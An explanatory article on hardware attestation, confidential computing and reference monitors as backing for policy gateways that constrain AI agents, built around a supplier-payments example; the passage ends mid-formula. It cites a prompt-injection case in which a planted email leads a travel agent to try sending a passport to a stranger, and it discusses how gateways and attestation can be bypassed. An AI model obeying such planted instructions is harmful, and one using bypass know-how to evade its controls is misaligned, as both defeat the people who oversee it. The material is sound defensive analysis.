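# Hardware attestation, supplier trust and the limits of software enforcement in AI systems

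## What software enforcement and hardware attestation are

In AI systems, software enforcement means restraining a model with a program, called a mediation layer, that sits between the model and whatever it can affect. When the model proposes an action, the mediation layer allows it, refuses it or records it. In hardware attestation, a computer produces signed evidence of its identity and the software it has loaded, and another party checks that evidence. Attestation is relevant to software enforcement because a mediation layer runs on a computer, and whoever controls that computer can usually change what the layer does.

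A company might give an AI agent the job of paying its suppliers. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. It reads invoices and email, works out what the company owes, and issues a tool call, a structured request such as an order to pay 900 euros to a given account. The request goes to a policy gateway, a program that checks it against the company's rules (approved payees, a daily ceiling, a human signature above some amount) and forwards it to the bank only if it passes. The gateway holds the bank credential, which the agent has no access to.

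The company rents all the machines from a cloud provider. It runs the gateway in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host. The agent's model runs on an attached GPU, the accelerator chip that does most of the arithmetic. Cloud providers already rent out these parts. *Expanded Confidential Computing portfolio and introducing Confidential Accelerators for AI workloads* (Lugani and Porter, 2024) announced Google's versions. By October 2024, customers could rent confidential virtual machines on AMD and Intel processors, and one with an NVIDIA H100 GPU was available in preview.

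*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system similar to the payments gateway. In its running example, a travel agency's agent books a three-night trip for a family with a budget of 2,000 euros. Each tool call must carry a machine-checkable proof that it keeps to the agreed contract, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof before the call runs. When a planted email tells the agent to send the family's passport to a stranger's address, the agent tries to do so, but the Airlock blocks the call because the only approved recipient is the consulate. No part of the system had to recognise the email as an attack. The main attraction of software enforcement is that the limit holds whether the agent is careful, confused or working for someone else. But this depends on certain assumptions about the Airlock and the machine it runs on. The family and the agency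 both use attestation to check the Airlock's running software before they sign the contract.

### The gateway as a reference monitor

More than fifty years ago, security engineers worked out the requirements for a program like the gateway. The US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, but worried that a legitimate user might write a hostile program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. It checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the allowed operations in the cells. In the payments case, the agent is a row, each supplier's account is a column, and a cell might hold "pay, up to 1,000 euros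 a day".

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- it must run on every reference, with no other route to the target ("always invoked");
- it must be tamper-proof;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The HIS 635, a commercial mainframe of the day running the GCOS III operating system, failed all of them. A bounds register in the hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory. But programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system's supervisor, which mostly ran with the bounds check switched off, so the hardware did not check every reference. If the supervisor was counted as the monitor instead, the monitor and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it in a number of exercises.

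In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder stated the always-invoked requirement as a general design principle called complete mediation, under which every access to every object must be checked for authority. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and they were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. If the payments gateway caches a supplier's approval and the company strikes the supplier off at noon, the gateway will still pay that supplier at one o'clock. They also gave a good reason for keeping the mechanism small. An unwanted access path does not show up in ordinary use, so somebody has to find it by reading the software line by line and physically examining the hardware.

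Agent gateways use this design but check tool calls instead of memory references. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor whose decisions depend partly on history, such as which model call produced a message and which approvals lie behind a request. Every call must also pass through the gateway. In the design in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), the cloud interfaces that an agent might try to change enforce this by rejecting every credential except the broker's. The payments gateway works the same way, since the bank accepts only the credential that the gateway holds.

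Claims of complete coverage still deserve some suspicion. *Governed MCP* (2026) puts a tool gateway inside an operating system's kernel. The paper first claimed that the gateway mediated 100 percent of 123 paths, but later withdrew the claim and disclosed six paths from ordinary programs into the kernel that the gateway did not yet check.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) presents a monitor for agents from different organisations in about 350 lines of Python, which one person could read in an afternoon. But most of what has to work is outside that code. The monitor depends on a Python interpreter, an operating system and the machine they run on, and its attestation check relies on reports that the calling agent's own host generates.

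### The layers beneath the gateway

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure could break a given security guarantee. For the guarantee "no payment above the ceiling" on an ordinary rented server, it includes the gateway's own code and the operating system around it. The hypervisor runs below them and divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each of which looks to its software like a separate computer. The next layer down is firmware, which suppliers store in chips and circuit boards and which runs before the operating system starts, and in some cases alongside it. The chips are below the firmware. At the bottom is a root of trust, a component that everyone has to assume works correctly because nothing beneath it checks it.

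Software enforcement depends on the hardware beneath it, as a simple design in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper shows. A processor register holds the lowest memory address a program may use and the length of its range, and circuitry checks every memory reference against that range. A program that could change these values could escape its range, so the processor accepts new ones only while the privileged state bit is on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only through an instruction that, in the same step, hands control to the supervisor at a planned entry point. The hardware therefore protects the supervisor from the programs above it, but nothing in the scheme protects the supervisor from the hardware itself.

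The same applies to the payments gateway. It can be tamper-proof against the agent because the operating system and the hypervisor keep the agent out of its memory, but it has no such defence against either of them.

Anderson knew that the argument depended on assumptions about the machine. He defined the checking mechanism as a combination of hardware and software, and his model assumed that the hardware works properly and that the machine has adequate physical security. Anderson also raised a concern about suppliers that is still relevant. Where the manufacturer maintains the software base, the customer cannot certify that nobody has inserted a "trap door", a hidden entrance that suspends the controls. The panel's remedy was to have cleared people write the security-critical parts in a secure environment, which was an option for the Air Force but is not one for a company that rents servers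 by the hour.

Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a practitioner's blog post, explains the difference in terms of ownership. A kernel could isolate processes, and a hypervisor could isolate virtual machines, because each sat below what it isolated. The owner could rely on those boundaries because the owner also controlled the layer underneath. In the cloud, somebody else owns that layer, the firmware and the building, and decides who shares the machine.

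If the payments company runs its gateway on an ordinary virtual machine, whoever controls the hypervisor can read and write the gateway's memory. That person could raise the ceiling from 1,000 euros to a million, or replace the instruction that refuses a payment with one that approves it. The simplest attack is to copy the bank credential and pay from another computer. The bank would receive the right credential, but the gateway would never run, so complete mediation would fail. A mathematical proof that the gateway's code is correct would not prevent any of these attacks. Even if the cloud provider is honest, a stolen administrator account or a flaw in the hypervisor would give an outsider the same powers.

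### What the hardware adds

Processor makers have responded with trusted execution environments, which are regions of computation that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) defines this isolation as covering privileged software such as the operating system and the hypervisor. A confidential virtual machine is a trusted execution environment that contains a whole virtual machine, so existing software can run inside it with little change. Red Hat's *Confidential computing platform specific details* lists competing versions from AMD, Intel, Arm and IBM. For the payments company, this means fewer things can break the guarantee. The provider can still switch the machine off, but its hypervisor should no longer be able to read the credential or edit the rules.

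Isolation does not help much unless the company can verify remotely that it is in place and that the right gateway is running inside it. Otherwise, an attacker could swap in a lookalike program and receive the bank credential when the company sends it. With attestation, the processor signs a report of what it has loaded, and the company releases the credential only after checking that report.

Hardware attestation relies on three cryptographic tools. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A certificate chain is a series of signed statements, each certifying the next key, that links the key in a particular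 chip to a key the manufacturer publishes.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system of this kind. It runs a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, inside a trusted execution environment on Amazon's cloud. Anyone who received an answer from the agent could check that the published guardrail code had run on it. In simulated attacks, the check detected every altered guardrail, report and answer. The protected version took 25 to 38 percent longer to screen and generate responses, and it needed a server that cost about 18 times as much per hour as the small one that would otherwise have been enough.

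Jin and colleagues say they trust Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code correctly and to protect the environment's private keys, and both points matter for the payments gateway. The term "trusted execution environment" therefore does not specify whose components are in the trusted computing base. In Amazon's product, that base includes the cloud provider's hypervisor, whereas the AMD and Intel designs are meant to exclude it.

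One of the two guardrails that Jin and colleagues tested, a content-safety model named Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples. The signed evidence was still sound, because it covered only whether the guardrail ran. The researchers warn against advertising such evidence as proof of safety, and the same warning applies to a gateway with badly written payment rules.

Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry standards body, points out that machine-learning work moves data from the main processor to accelerators such as GPUs, so the data must be protected there too. Newer accelerators can set up an encrypted link that ends inside the confidential virtual machine, which keeps the host's operating system out of the exchange. If the payments gateway uses its own model, running on a GPU, to judge whether an invoice looks forged, the GPU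 and its firmware must also work correctly.

### Industry's case for hardware beneath agents

Companies that make and rent this hardware have been pressing the case with governments. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, wrote to the UK government on 27 February about a "trust gap" between the owner of a model and the cloud provider whose administrators can access it. It advised assuming that the infrastructure itself is untrusted.

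The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, addressed to the US standards agency NIST, discusses a case closer to the payments agent. The consortium expects that as agents begin to pay for services, attackers will target the wallet and signing keys in the agents' memory. It wants policies requiring any agent that can make financial transactions to keep its keys in either a certified hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for holding keys) or a trusted execution environment. The consortium's summary, *Securing the Agentic Future*, goes further and calls for hardware-enforced trust as "a foundational layer of AI infrastructure".

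These submissions come from suppliers recommending their own products. According to its *Leadership* page, the Confidential Computing Consortium's governing board includes AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, which sell the chips, and Microsoft and Google, which rent out machines built on them. The board's chair, Nelly Porter, leads confidential computing at Google and co-wrote the 2024 announcement of Google's confidential machines with GPUs. The consortium was one of many respondents to the NIST request, which drew more than 80 substantive comments by Wallsten and Lam's count in *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026). The submissions are good evidence of what this part of the industry wants, but much weaker evidence that agents need it.

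The consortium has made some admissions against its own interest. It told NIST that trusted execution environments do not protect against every physical attack, and it told the UK government that isolation does not stop an attacker who plants false instructions in an agent's memory. A forged invoice that satisfies the payment rules is still paid on attested hardware.

The consortium and the Unmitigated Risk post disagree more sharply about the cloud provider. The consortium holds that attestation can let the operator of a host prove that it cannot tamper with an agent or inspect it while it runs. The Unmitigated Risk post, whose author builds attested signing services and does not object to the technology itself, argues that this claim is oversold. It says a cloud environment can support narrow claims that an outsider can check, such as that a given service ran a given program, but cannot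 stop a determined operator who has the servers in its own building. If that is right, the payments company can learn which gateway it is talking to but must still rely on the provider not to attack the machine.

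## What a signed hardware report proves

The consortium and its critic at least agree that attestation can support a narrow claim, that a particular machine loaded a particular program. Several parties have to do their part before the payments company can rely on even that much. The usual names for them come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document better known as RFC 9334, define each role by what it produces and consumes:

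- The attester is the machine under examination. It produces evidence about its own state, which here is the signed report from the processor that runs the gateway.
- The endorser is usually the manufacturer. It issues endorsements, such as a certificate stating that a signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
- The reference value provider supplies the measurements to expect. The company can do this for the gateway's code, and the chip maker does it for the firmware.
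- The verifier compares the evidence with the endorsements and reference values, following a policy, and issues a result.
- The relying party acts on the result. In the payments case, this is a key service that holds the bank credential and decides whether to release it.

One organisation can fill several roles. The payments company could run its own verifier alongside the key service, or use one run by someone else. An outside verifier saves work, since the key service then needs only that verifier's public key instead of certificates from every chip maker. But anyone who broke into the verifier could make it approve any machine.

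### Measured boot

A program can't give reliable evidence about itself, because a tampered copy could send the hash of the original. Measured boot avoids this problem by having each component hash the next one before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), records the result and then starts the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel. If someone has altered the bootloader, its hash is recorded before any of its code runs. The code in read-only memory is the root of trust, and the verifier can rely only on the manufacturer's claims about it.

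On many computers the record sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a small set of registers for this purpose. Software can't write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only extend the register, and the chip then computes

new = H(old || measurement)

where H is a hash function and || means joining two values end to end. The register starts from a fixed value, usually zero, when the machine restarts. However many components load, it still holds a single hash, and that hash depends on every component and on their order.

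For example, suppose each measurement is a two-digit number, and a toy version of H joins the register's value and the new measurement into a four-digit number, then keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 00. The firmware's measurement is 12, so the register becomes 12. The bootloader's measurement is 45, and 1245 leaves a remainder of 81, so the register becomes 81. The kernel's measurement is 78, and 8178 leaves a remainder of 30, so the register ends at 30.

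| Boot sequence | After first | After second | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware 12, bootloader 45, kernel 78 | 12 | 81 | 30 |
| Firmware 12, altered bootloader 46, kernel 78 | 12 | 82 | 33 |
| Firmware 12, kernel 78, bootloader 45 | 12 | 17 | 96 |

In the toy version, an attacker with the altered bootloader could hide the change by loading an extra component whose measurement is 29. Since 8229 leaves a remainder of 81, the register would return to its approved sequence of values and still end at 30. With SHA-384, a standard hash function with a 384-bit output, nobody knows a practical way to find such a component.

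When a verifier asks, the TPM signs the register values together with a number the verifier supplied. A wrong final value doesn't reveal which component changed, so the machine normally also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recalculates the register values from the log and compares them with the signed ones. The result is reliable only if the firmware passed correct measurements to the TPM, because the TPM only stores what it receives.

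### Measuring a virtual machine at launch

Measured boot on a physical server covers the host's firmware and operating system. That doesn't suit a tenant like the payments company, which wants to exclude the cloud provider's host software from its trusted computing base. Measurement of a confidential virtual machine starts instead with the virtual machine's own initial contents.

Intel (2025) describes the steps for its version, TDX. The TDX module, a piece of Intel software, sits between the hypervisor and the confidential virtual machines. To build a virtual machine, the hypervisor calls the module to add pages of memory one at a time. The module adds each page's address to a running SHA-384 hash, and the hypervisor can have it add the page's contents too, in 256-byte chunks. The loader may leave a page's contents out of the hash if the virtual machine will wipe the page before use. When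 the hypervisor signals that the build is finished, the module accepts no more pages and finalizes the hash, which is the launch measurement.

The provider's hypervisor controls what is loaded, but it doesn't compute the record of what it loaded. If it substitutes a gateway without the payment ceiling, the launch measurement changes, provided the measurement covers the gateway's code.

A launch image often contains little more than virtual firmware, which then loads an operating system from disk. TDX has four more registers for this stage. They start at zero, and software inside the virtual machine extends them with the same formula as a TPM's registers. A TDX report can contain both a launch measurement, which the module computes from outside the virtual machine, and the results of a measured boot inside it. The launch measurement covers the first software that is supposed to extend the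 registers, so an attacker who replaced that software with a version that doesn't extend them would change the measurement.

AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, does this work in firmware on a separate security processor. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) lists the commands the hypervisor uses to start a launch, add pages and finish. The resulting report contains a single 48-byte launch measurement, according to the field sizes in Debian's *abi.go*, a source file for programs that handle these reports. Operators can include many components in that measurement. In the commercial confidential virtual machine documented in Secret Network's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation report key fields*, it covers the firmware, the kernel and its command line, the file systems and the configuration file that lists which containers to run.

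### One report, from boot to decision

Suppose the payments gateway has just started in a TDX virtual machine. It has its code and payment rules but no bank credential, so it can't pay anyone yet. It contacts the company's key service, which replies with a nonce, a long random number the service has never used before.

The gateway passes the nonce to the TDX module and requests a report. The module assembles the processor's security version, its own measurement and version, the launch measurement, the four registers and the data the gateway supplied. It protects them with a checksum made with a key that only the processor can access, so only software on the same machine can verify it. To let outsiders verify the report, the gateway has the host pass it to a quoting enclave, a small Intel-certified program that the processor also isolates. The enclave verifies the checksum and signs the contents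 with its own key. Intel certifies that key through another enclave, giving the verifier a chain back to Intel. AMD's arrangement is shorter. The IETF draft *CoRIM-SEV* (2024) identifies the attester as dedicated hardware that runs only AMD-signed firmware.

The key service sends the signed report to the verifier, which makes five checks:

1. Certificate chain. Starting from the manufacturer's root key, which it already holds, the verifier checks each certificate down to the key that signed the report, and checks that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of them. A counterfeit or emulated processor should fail here.
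2. Signature. The verifier uses the certified key to check the signature on the report. If anyone has changed even one bit since signing, the check fails.
3. Nonce. The report must contain the number that the key service sent. A recording of last month's report will have the wrong one.
4. Firmware version. The processor's microcode and the TDX module, or AMD's firmware, must be at or above a minimum version. This catches genuine chips that run firmware with publicly known holes.
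5. Reference values. The launch measurement and the registers must match an approved configuration. The policy may accept one exact value or any of a list, for example while the company is moving from one gateway release to the next.

A nonce shows that the attester signed the report after the key service chose that number, but the measurements in the report may be much older. If a virtual machine has run since March, a report signed today will contain its launch measurement from March. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that the machine's state might change immediately after signing. As alternatives to nonces, they describe signed timestamps and identifiers that a central service issues at intervals. Timestamps need a dependable clock, but many trusted execution environments only have access to a clock outside their protection.

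The version check needs hardware support too, or a host could install old firmware and report a newer number. A separate Intel white paper describes a loader that checks the TDX module's signature and records its measurement and version in hardware registers, so the module doesn't supply its own version. On AMD machines, the host can commit to the current firmware, which blocks a return to earlier versions and updates the number in the reports, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. Intel also allows the TDX module to change while a virtual machine is running, so a report gives the module's version both when the virtual machine was created and when the report was made. The specification assumes that such updates only install a more secure module.

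### What follows when every check passes

If all five checks pass, the payments company knows that a key certified by Intel signed this report after the key service chose its nonce. According to the report, a confidential virtual machine started with the approved contents, on a processor and module with sufficiently recent firmware. The company needs further assumptions to reach the stronger conclusion it wants, that its own gateway is now running unmodified behind working isolation.

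| What the cryptography shows | What the company must assume |
|---|---|
| The signing key's certificates lead to the manufacturer's root key | The manufacturer certifies only keys in genuine devices, and nobody has copied one out |
| Nobody has altered the report since signing | The hardware and firmware filled it in truthfully |
| The attester signed after the verifier chose the nonce | Nothing important has changed since the measurements |
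| The reported firmware version is high enough | That version isolates the virtual machine properly |
| The measurements equal the reference values | The approved code does what the company wants |

The assumptions about keys and firmware concern suppliers. An attacker who extracts a signing key can forge a report that passes all five checks. Badly written payment rules belong in the last row of the table.

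Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash used as a reference value means something to a customer only once it is tied to something like an audit of the code. The payments company can meet this condition by building the gateway itself from source that its engineers have read. If it buys the gateway as a finished product, a match shows only that the vendor's build is running. The group suggests that vendors commission one audit that all their customers rely on, or publish every deployed program in an open repository backed by a log that nobody can rewrite. The log stops an operator from hiding a malicious build after deploying it, but doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code.

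### Binding data to a report

The key service now has to get the credential to the virtual machine that the report describes. An impostor on the same network could forward the genuine gateway's report as its own and collect the credential. To prevent this, the gateway generates a new key pair in protected memory when it starts and puts a hash of the public key into the report next to the nonce. The key service checks this hash along with the rest of the report and encrypts the credential with that public key. An impostor that forwards the report can't decrypt the reply because it doesn't have the private key.

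AMD's report has 64 bytes for this kind of data, enough for two SHA-256 hashes, and Intel's has a similar field. A designer who needs to bind more can join the items and put a hash of the result in the field. In Secret Network's scheme, the field contains a fingerprint of the certificate that the virtual machine uses for encrypted web connections, so a customer can check that the connection ends inside the attested machine.

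The processor signs the bytes in this field without interpreting them. If the field contains a hash of a public key, this shows only that software in the virtual machine put it there. The verifier needs the measurements to confirm that this software was the approved gateway, which generates its keys properly and keeps the private key secret. The verifier should also check whether the guest or the host requested the report. Since October 2024, AMD's specification has also let the host request a report about a guest, and a field in the report shows which of them requested it.

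The same technique can attach a report to an agent's action. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, starts from a signed record of the action, its authorisation and its outcome. The agent's own software produces this record, so an operator who has secretly swapped the model can still produce a well-formed one. Sokolov proposes combining a hash of the outcome with a fresh nonce and including the result in a signed TPM report. One of the TPM's registers holds a measurement of the model.

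He tried this on a single workstation. A simulated boot extended four registers, one of them with a digest that stood for the model, and a small checking program had the good register values on file. He ran four cases:

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good state, fresh nonce | Attested | Signature valid, registers match |
| A different digest in the model's register | Contested | Signature valid, registers don't match |
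| Old report replayed against a new nonce | Expired | Nonce check fails |
| Forged outcome presented with a genuine report | Rejected | The outcome doesn't match the signed data |

All four verdicts came out as designed. The contested verdict is the most useful because the agent's record looks properly authorised, while the registers indicate a different model.

But Sokolov ran the experiment on swtpm, a program that imitates a security chip, and he presents the result as a test of feasibility on emulated hardware, with no hardware guarantee. The scheme is meant to catch a dishonest operator, but an operator who controls an emulator can take its signing key and produce any report he likes. The checking program also skipped endorsements (the first of the five checks above), and the model's digest was a label, not a hash of a real model file. Sokolov says that putting application data into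 a signed report is a standard technique. The experiment shows that his combination is coherent, but it has not yet been tested on a real chip with a real model.

Another limit would remain even with better hardware. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an auditor can't rerun the model on the same input and expect the same output. The binding ties an outcome to a machine state but doesn't show that the model would produce that outcome again.

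### Adding the GPU

The measurements in the processor's report don't cover the GPU that runs the gateway's invoice-checking model. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can produce their own reports. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. During start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from measurements of its boot hardware and signs the public half with an identity key embedded in the device. Software in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and receives a signed report.

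The checks on a GPU's report are largely similar to those on the processor's. The verifier follows the certificate chain, asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, and checks the signature. It then reads the versions of the GPU's driver and start-up firmware, downloads NVIDIA's lists of expected measurements for them, and compares the lists with the report entry by entry. NVIDIA is the endorser, the main source of reference values, and the operator of the revocation service.

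Two valid reports still don't show that the two chips are working together. A dishonest provider could attach the gateway's virtual machine to an unprotected card and fetch a valid GPU report from another server. Both reports would pass, but the company's invoices would go to the unprotected card, and whoever controlled that card could have it approve forgeries. Birkholz and colleagues cover this case with a general requirement that evidence be securely tied to the environment it describes. They call a machine made of separately attested parts a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts.

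Secret Network ties the reports together by placing the nonce from the GPU's report in the free field of the processor's report. The processor's signature then covers the number that the GPU signed, so a verifier can tell that software in the attested virtual machine handled this GPU report. The virtual machine also needs an encrypted link to the GPU, which uses a key that the two negotiate. As long as the software in the virtual machine checks that it negotiated the key with the same GPU that signed the report, a substitute card can't read the traffic.

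EnclaveX, built by Schambach and colleagues, releases secrets only after both reports pass. It also adds a third layer, because attesting a whole virtual machine leaves a gap in common deployments. Administrators of Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing containers across many machines, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and inspect its contents. EnclaveX therefore withholds the decryption keys until a measured kernel module has hashed the application itself and a separate service has approved the hash. The keys then go to the approved application, and an administrator who gets into the virtual machine shouldn't be able to find them there.

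The researchers timed 100 attestations of a TDX virtual machine with an H200 GPU. Each took 1.16 seconds on average, and the application layer added about 0.015 seconds. These figures are probably somewhat low. The verifier ran on the same host, which removed network delays. The researchers also skipped verifying the processor's reports, because it was a pre-production model that Intel's library couldn't verify, and ignored GPU measurements that their software didn't recognise. Even if attestation took several times longer, the payments company would hardly notice the delay at start-up. The delay would be more of a problem if the company attested again for every payment.

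### What the protection costs in speed

Running a model in protected mode also slows it down, and the published figures differ widely. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models with protection on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. When answering queries, well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 percent of their throughput, while standard serving software, used as shipped, lost 30 to 40 percent. For training on eight GPUs, the loss was 10 to 13 percent in most tests and 24 percent in one that used 8-bit arithmetic.

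The GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed, and the delays come from the encrypted connections around it. Each time the processor sends the GPU a piece of work, the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds. One serving program sent work about 185 times for every step of output, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that takes 4.5 milliseconds without protection. Bundling the work into fewer submissions removes most of this delay. Some serving software also loses time because protected mode makes it wait for each result to be copied back to the processor, and a software patch largely fixes that.

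Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid, and it reduces performance most when the input is long and the output is short. With eight GPUs and 1,024 tokens (word fragments) of input, the loss was 14.4 percent for 256 tokens of output but 1.1 percent for 2,048. An invoice checker that processes several pages and answers "genuine" or "forged" would be near the high end of that range if its model needs several GPUs. On one GPU with patched software, the median loss across ten combinations of input and output length was 1.2 percent.

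Schambach and colleagues found much larger losses on the older H200. Throughput fell by 35 to 63 percent, and the loss shrank as the server handled more requests at once. The smallest loss is close to what Asad and Grunseid saw with unpatched software, so software may explain much of the gap, though the hardware also differed. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has an obvious interest in reporting low losses, but they also published results for the configurations that performed badly, which makes their low figures easier to believe. A buyer should treat a loss of 1 to 3 percent as what a careful team can reach, and expect considerably larger losses from a default installation.

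### A failed check has to withhold something

A company that pays for hardware attestation gains no security unless something depends on the verifier's result. Trusted Computing Group points out that a verifier has no effect on security if it writes its results to a log nobody reads. In RFC 9334, the relying party uses the result, and by default it treats a machine as non-compliant until it has a satisfactory one.

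In the payments case, that something is the bank credential. The gateway's image must not contain it, and the key service must be its only source. The credential should also expire after, say, a day, because a failed check can't take back a credential the gateway already has. People will want to weaken these rules. If the verifier goes down on payday, somebody will suggest keeping a spare copy of the credential in a configuration file. A tampered gateway could then fail every check and still pay anyone. The pressure is greater in an AI data centre because, as the group notes, one false alarm can mean rejecting hardware worth millions.

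## Where the coverage of a report ends

Withholding the bank credential protects the payments company only against changes that show up in the report. Many changes don't, even when every chip works as its maker designed it. Some happen at a level of the machine too low for the report to describe. Others concern what the approved code does, what it reads after starting, or which machine the company is really connected to.

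### The attestation floor

The machine under the gateway is a stack of layers, each of which loads the one above it. The attestation floor is the lowest layer for which the report contains a hash. The verifier has to trust a supplier for everything beneath it. The term has no standard definition, and RFC 9334 doesn't use it. Another writer might set the floor at a layer for which the report gives only a version number. The stricter definition is more useful here because a hash changes whenever anyone changes the code, while the supplier assigns the version number.

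| Layer | What an Intel TDX report contains |
|---|---|
| Gateway and operating system | Hashes, in the four registers |
| Virtual firmware | A hash, in the launch measurement |
| TDX module | A hash and a version number |
| Processor microcode | A security version number |
| Processor circuits and built-in keys | Nothing, apart from what Intel's certificates imply |

Here, the lowest layer with a hash in the report is the TDX module. AMD's reports give version numbers for the security processor's firmware but no hash of it, so the lowest layer with a hash is the virtual firmware, one layer higher. Intel's customers usually get the expected hash of the module from Intel anyway, so this difference matters less than it might seem.

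Each chip that signs its own report also has a layer that the report doesn't cover. The GPU's report covers its firmware and settings, but the verifier has to trust NVIDIA about the circuits. A disk that signs nothing isn't covered at all, so the gateway has to encrypt and check whatever it stores there.

### Approved code can still be unsafe

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. Suppose the gateway keeps the day's running total in memory and loses it whenever it restarts. An agent that can crash the gateway, perhaps with a malformed invoice, can then spend the daily limit several times in one day. The report after each restart still shows the approved hash, because the bug is in the approved code.

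An audit might find this mistake, but auditors mostly read source code, whereas the processor hashes the compiled program. A tampered compiler or build server could add something the auditors never saw. A reproducible build closes this gap because it produces bit-for-bit identical output from the same source, whoever runs it. The company can therefore compile the audited source itself and compare the hash with the one in the report.

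A transparency log, the kind of unalterable public record that Trusted Computing Group recommends, addresses a different risk, that the vendor might secretly give one customer a special build. If the key service accepts only measurements that appear in the log, and everyone sees the same log, the vendor can't do this without leaving a public trace.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, is a deployed example. When Apple announced the service in June 2024, it promised to publish the measurements of all code running on the servers in an append-only log, along with the software image of every production build. A user's device sends data only to servers that can attest to running software listed in the log.

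Apple allowed up to 90 days after a log entry to publish the matching image, so a device may trust a build that no outsider has yet inspected. It also promised source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so researchers have to study most of the system in compiled form and can't rebuild it. Apple still discloses far more than most cloud services do, which makes it hard to hide a build. But this disclosure doesn't show that any particular build is free of mistakes like the one with the running total.

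### Rules and weights outside the measurement

Even a perfect audit of the gateway's code wouldn't cover a file that the code reads later. Suppose the company's engineers want to adjust payment limits without rebuilding the gateway, so they have it download a policy file from cloud storage each time it starts. The measurements would cover the code that fetches the file but not the file's contents.

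The company runs two of these machines. Machine A's file sets a ceiling of 1,000 euros. Somebody with write access to machine B's storage has raised its ceiling to a million. Both machines load the same firmware, bootloader and kernel, so both registers end at 30 in the earlier toy arithmetic for measured boot. The two reports match in every field that the verifier compares with a reference value, so the key service gives both machines the bank credential. Machine B, running the code that the company approved, then authorises a payment of 900,000 euros.

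The engineers could fix this in several ways:

- Put the file in the image. This is the simplest option, but every change to a limit then needs a new image and a new reference value.
- Measure the file. The gateway hashes the downloaded file and extends a register before applying it. If the files have toy measurements of 11 and 12, machine A's register goes from 30 to 4 and machine B's goes from 30 to 5. The gateway must apply the same bytes that it hashed, because a second download might return a different file.
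- Sign the file. The measured code contains a public key and refuses any file without a valid signature. The report then shows who can set the rules but not what they are, and an attacker could supply last year's signed file unless the gateway also checks its age.

Measuring the file is probably the best choice for payment limits, which change too often to build a new image each time but are too important to leave out of the report. The gateway should measure the file before it asks for the credential. If it reloads the file while running, it has to measure each new version, and the company will learn of the change only by asking for another report.

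The same problem arises with model weights, the numbers that determine what a model does. The gateway's invoice checker might consist of a small serving program and 15 GB of weights on a disk. If the measurements cover only the program, the provider can substitute weights trained to classify every invoice as genuine. Sokolov's experiment reserved a register for the model but stored only a label in it.

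In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs on an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 and hashes the real weights. Measured software loads the inputs into protected memory, hashes them, runs the requested operation and hashes the output. It then puts these hashes, the operation's name and the verifier's challenge in the report's free field. The researchers call this property attestation, because the report supports a statement about how the inputs and outputs are related.

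A report on a model evaluation covers the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model), the test set and the score. The payments company could ask for such a report on the invoice checker. If later reports on the checker's answers contain the same hash of the weights, the company knows that the model judging its invoices is the one that got that score. The score is some evidence of how the model behaves, which a hash of the weights alone wouldn't provide, but it is only as good as the test.

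Large datasets need a different kind of hash. They often stay on a disk that the host controls, and training software reads their records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would come out differently each time. PAL\*M multiplies the hashes of the records instead:

MSH = h(d₁ || 1) × h(d₂ || 2) × … × h(dₙ || n) mod q

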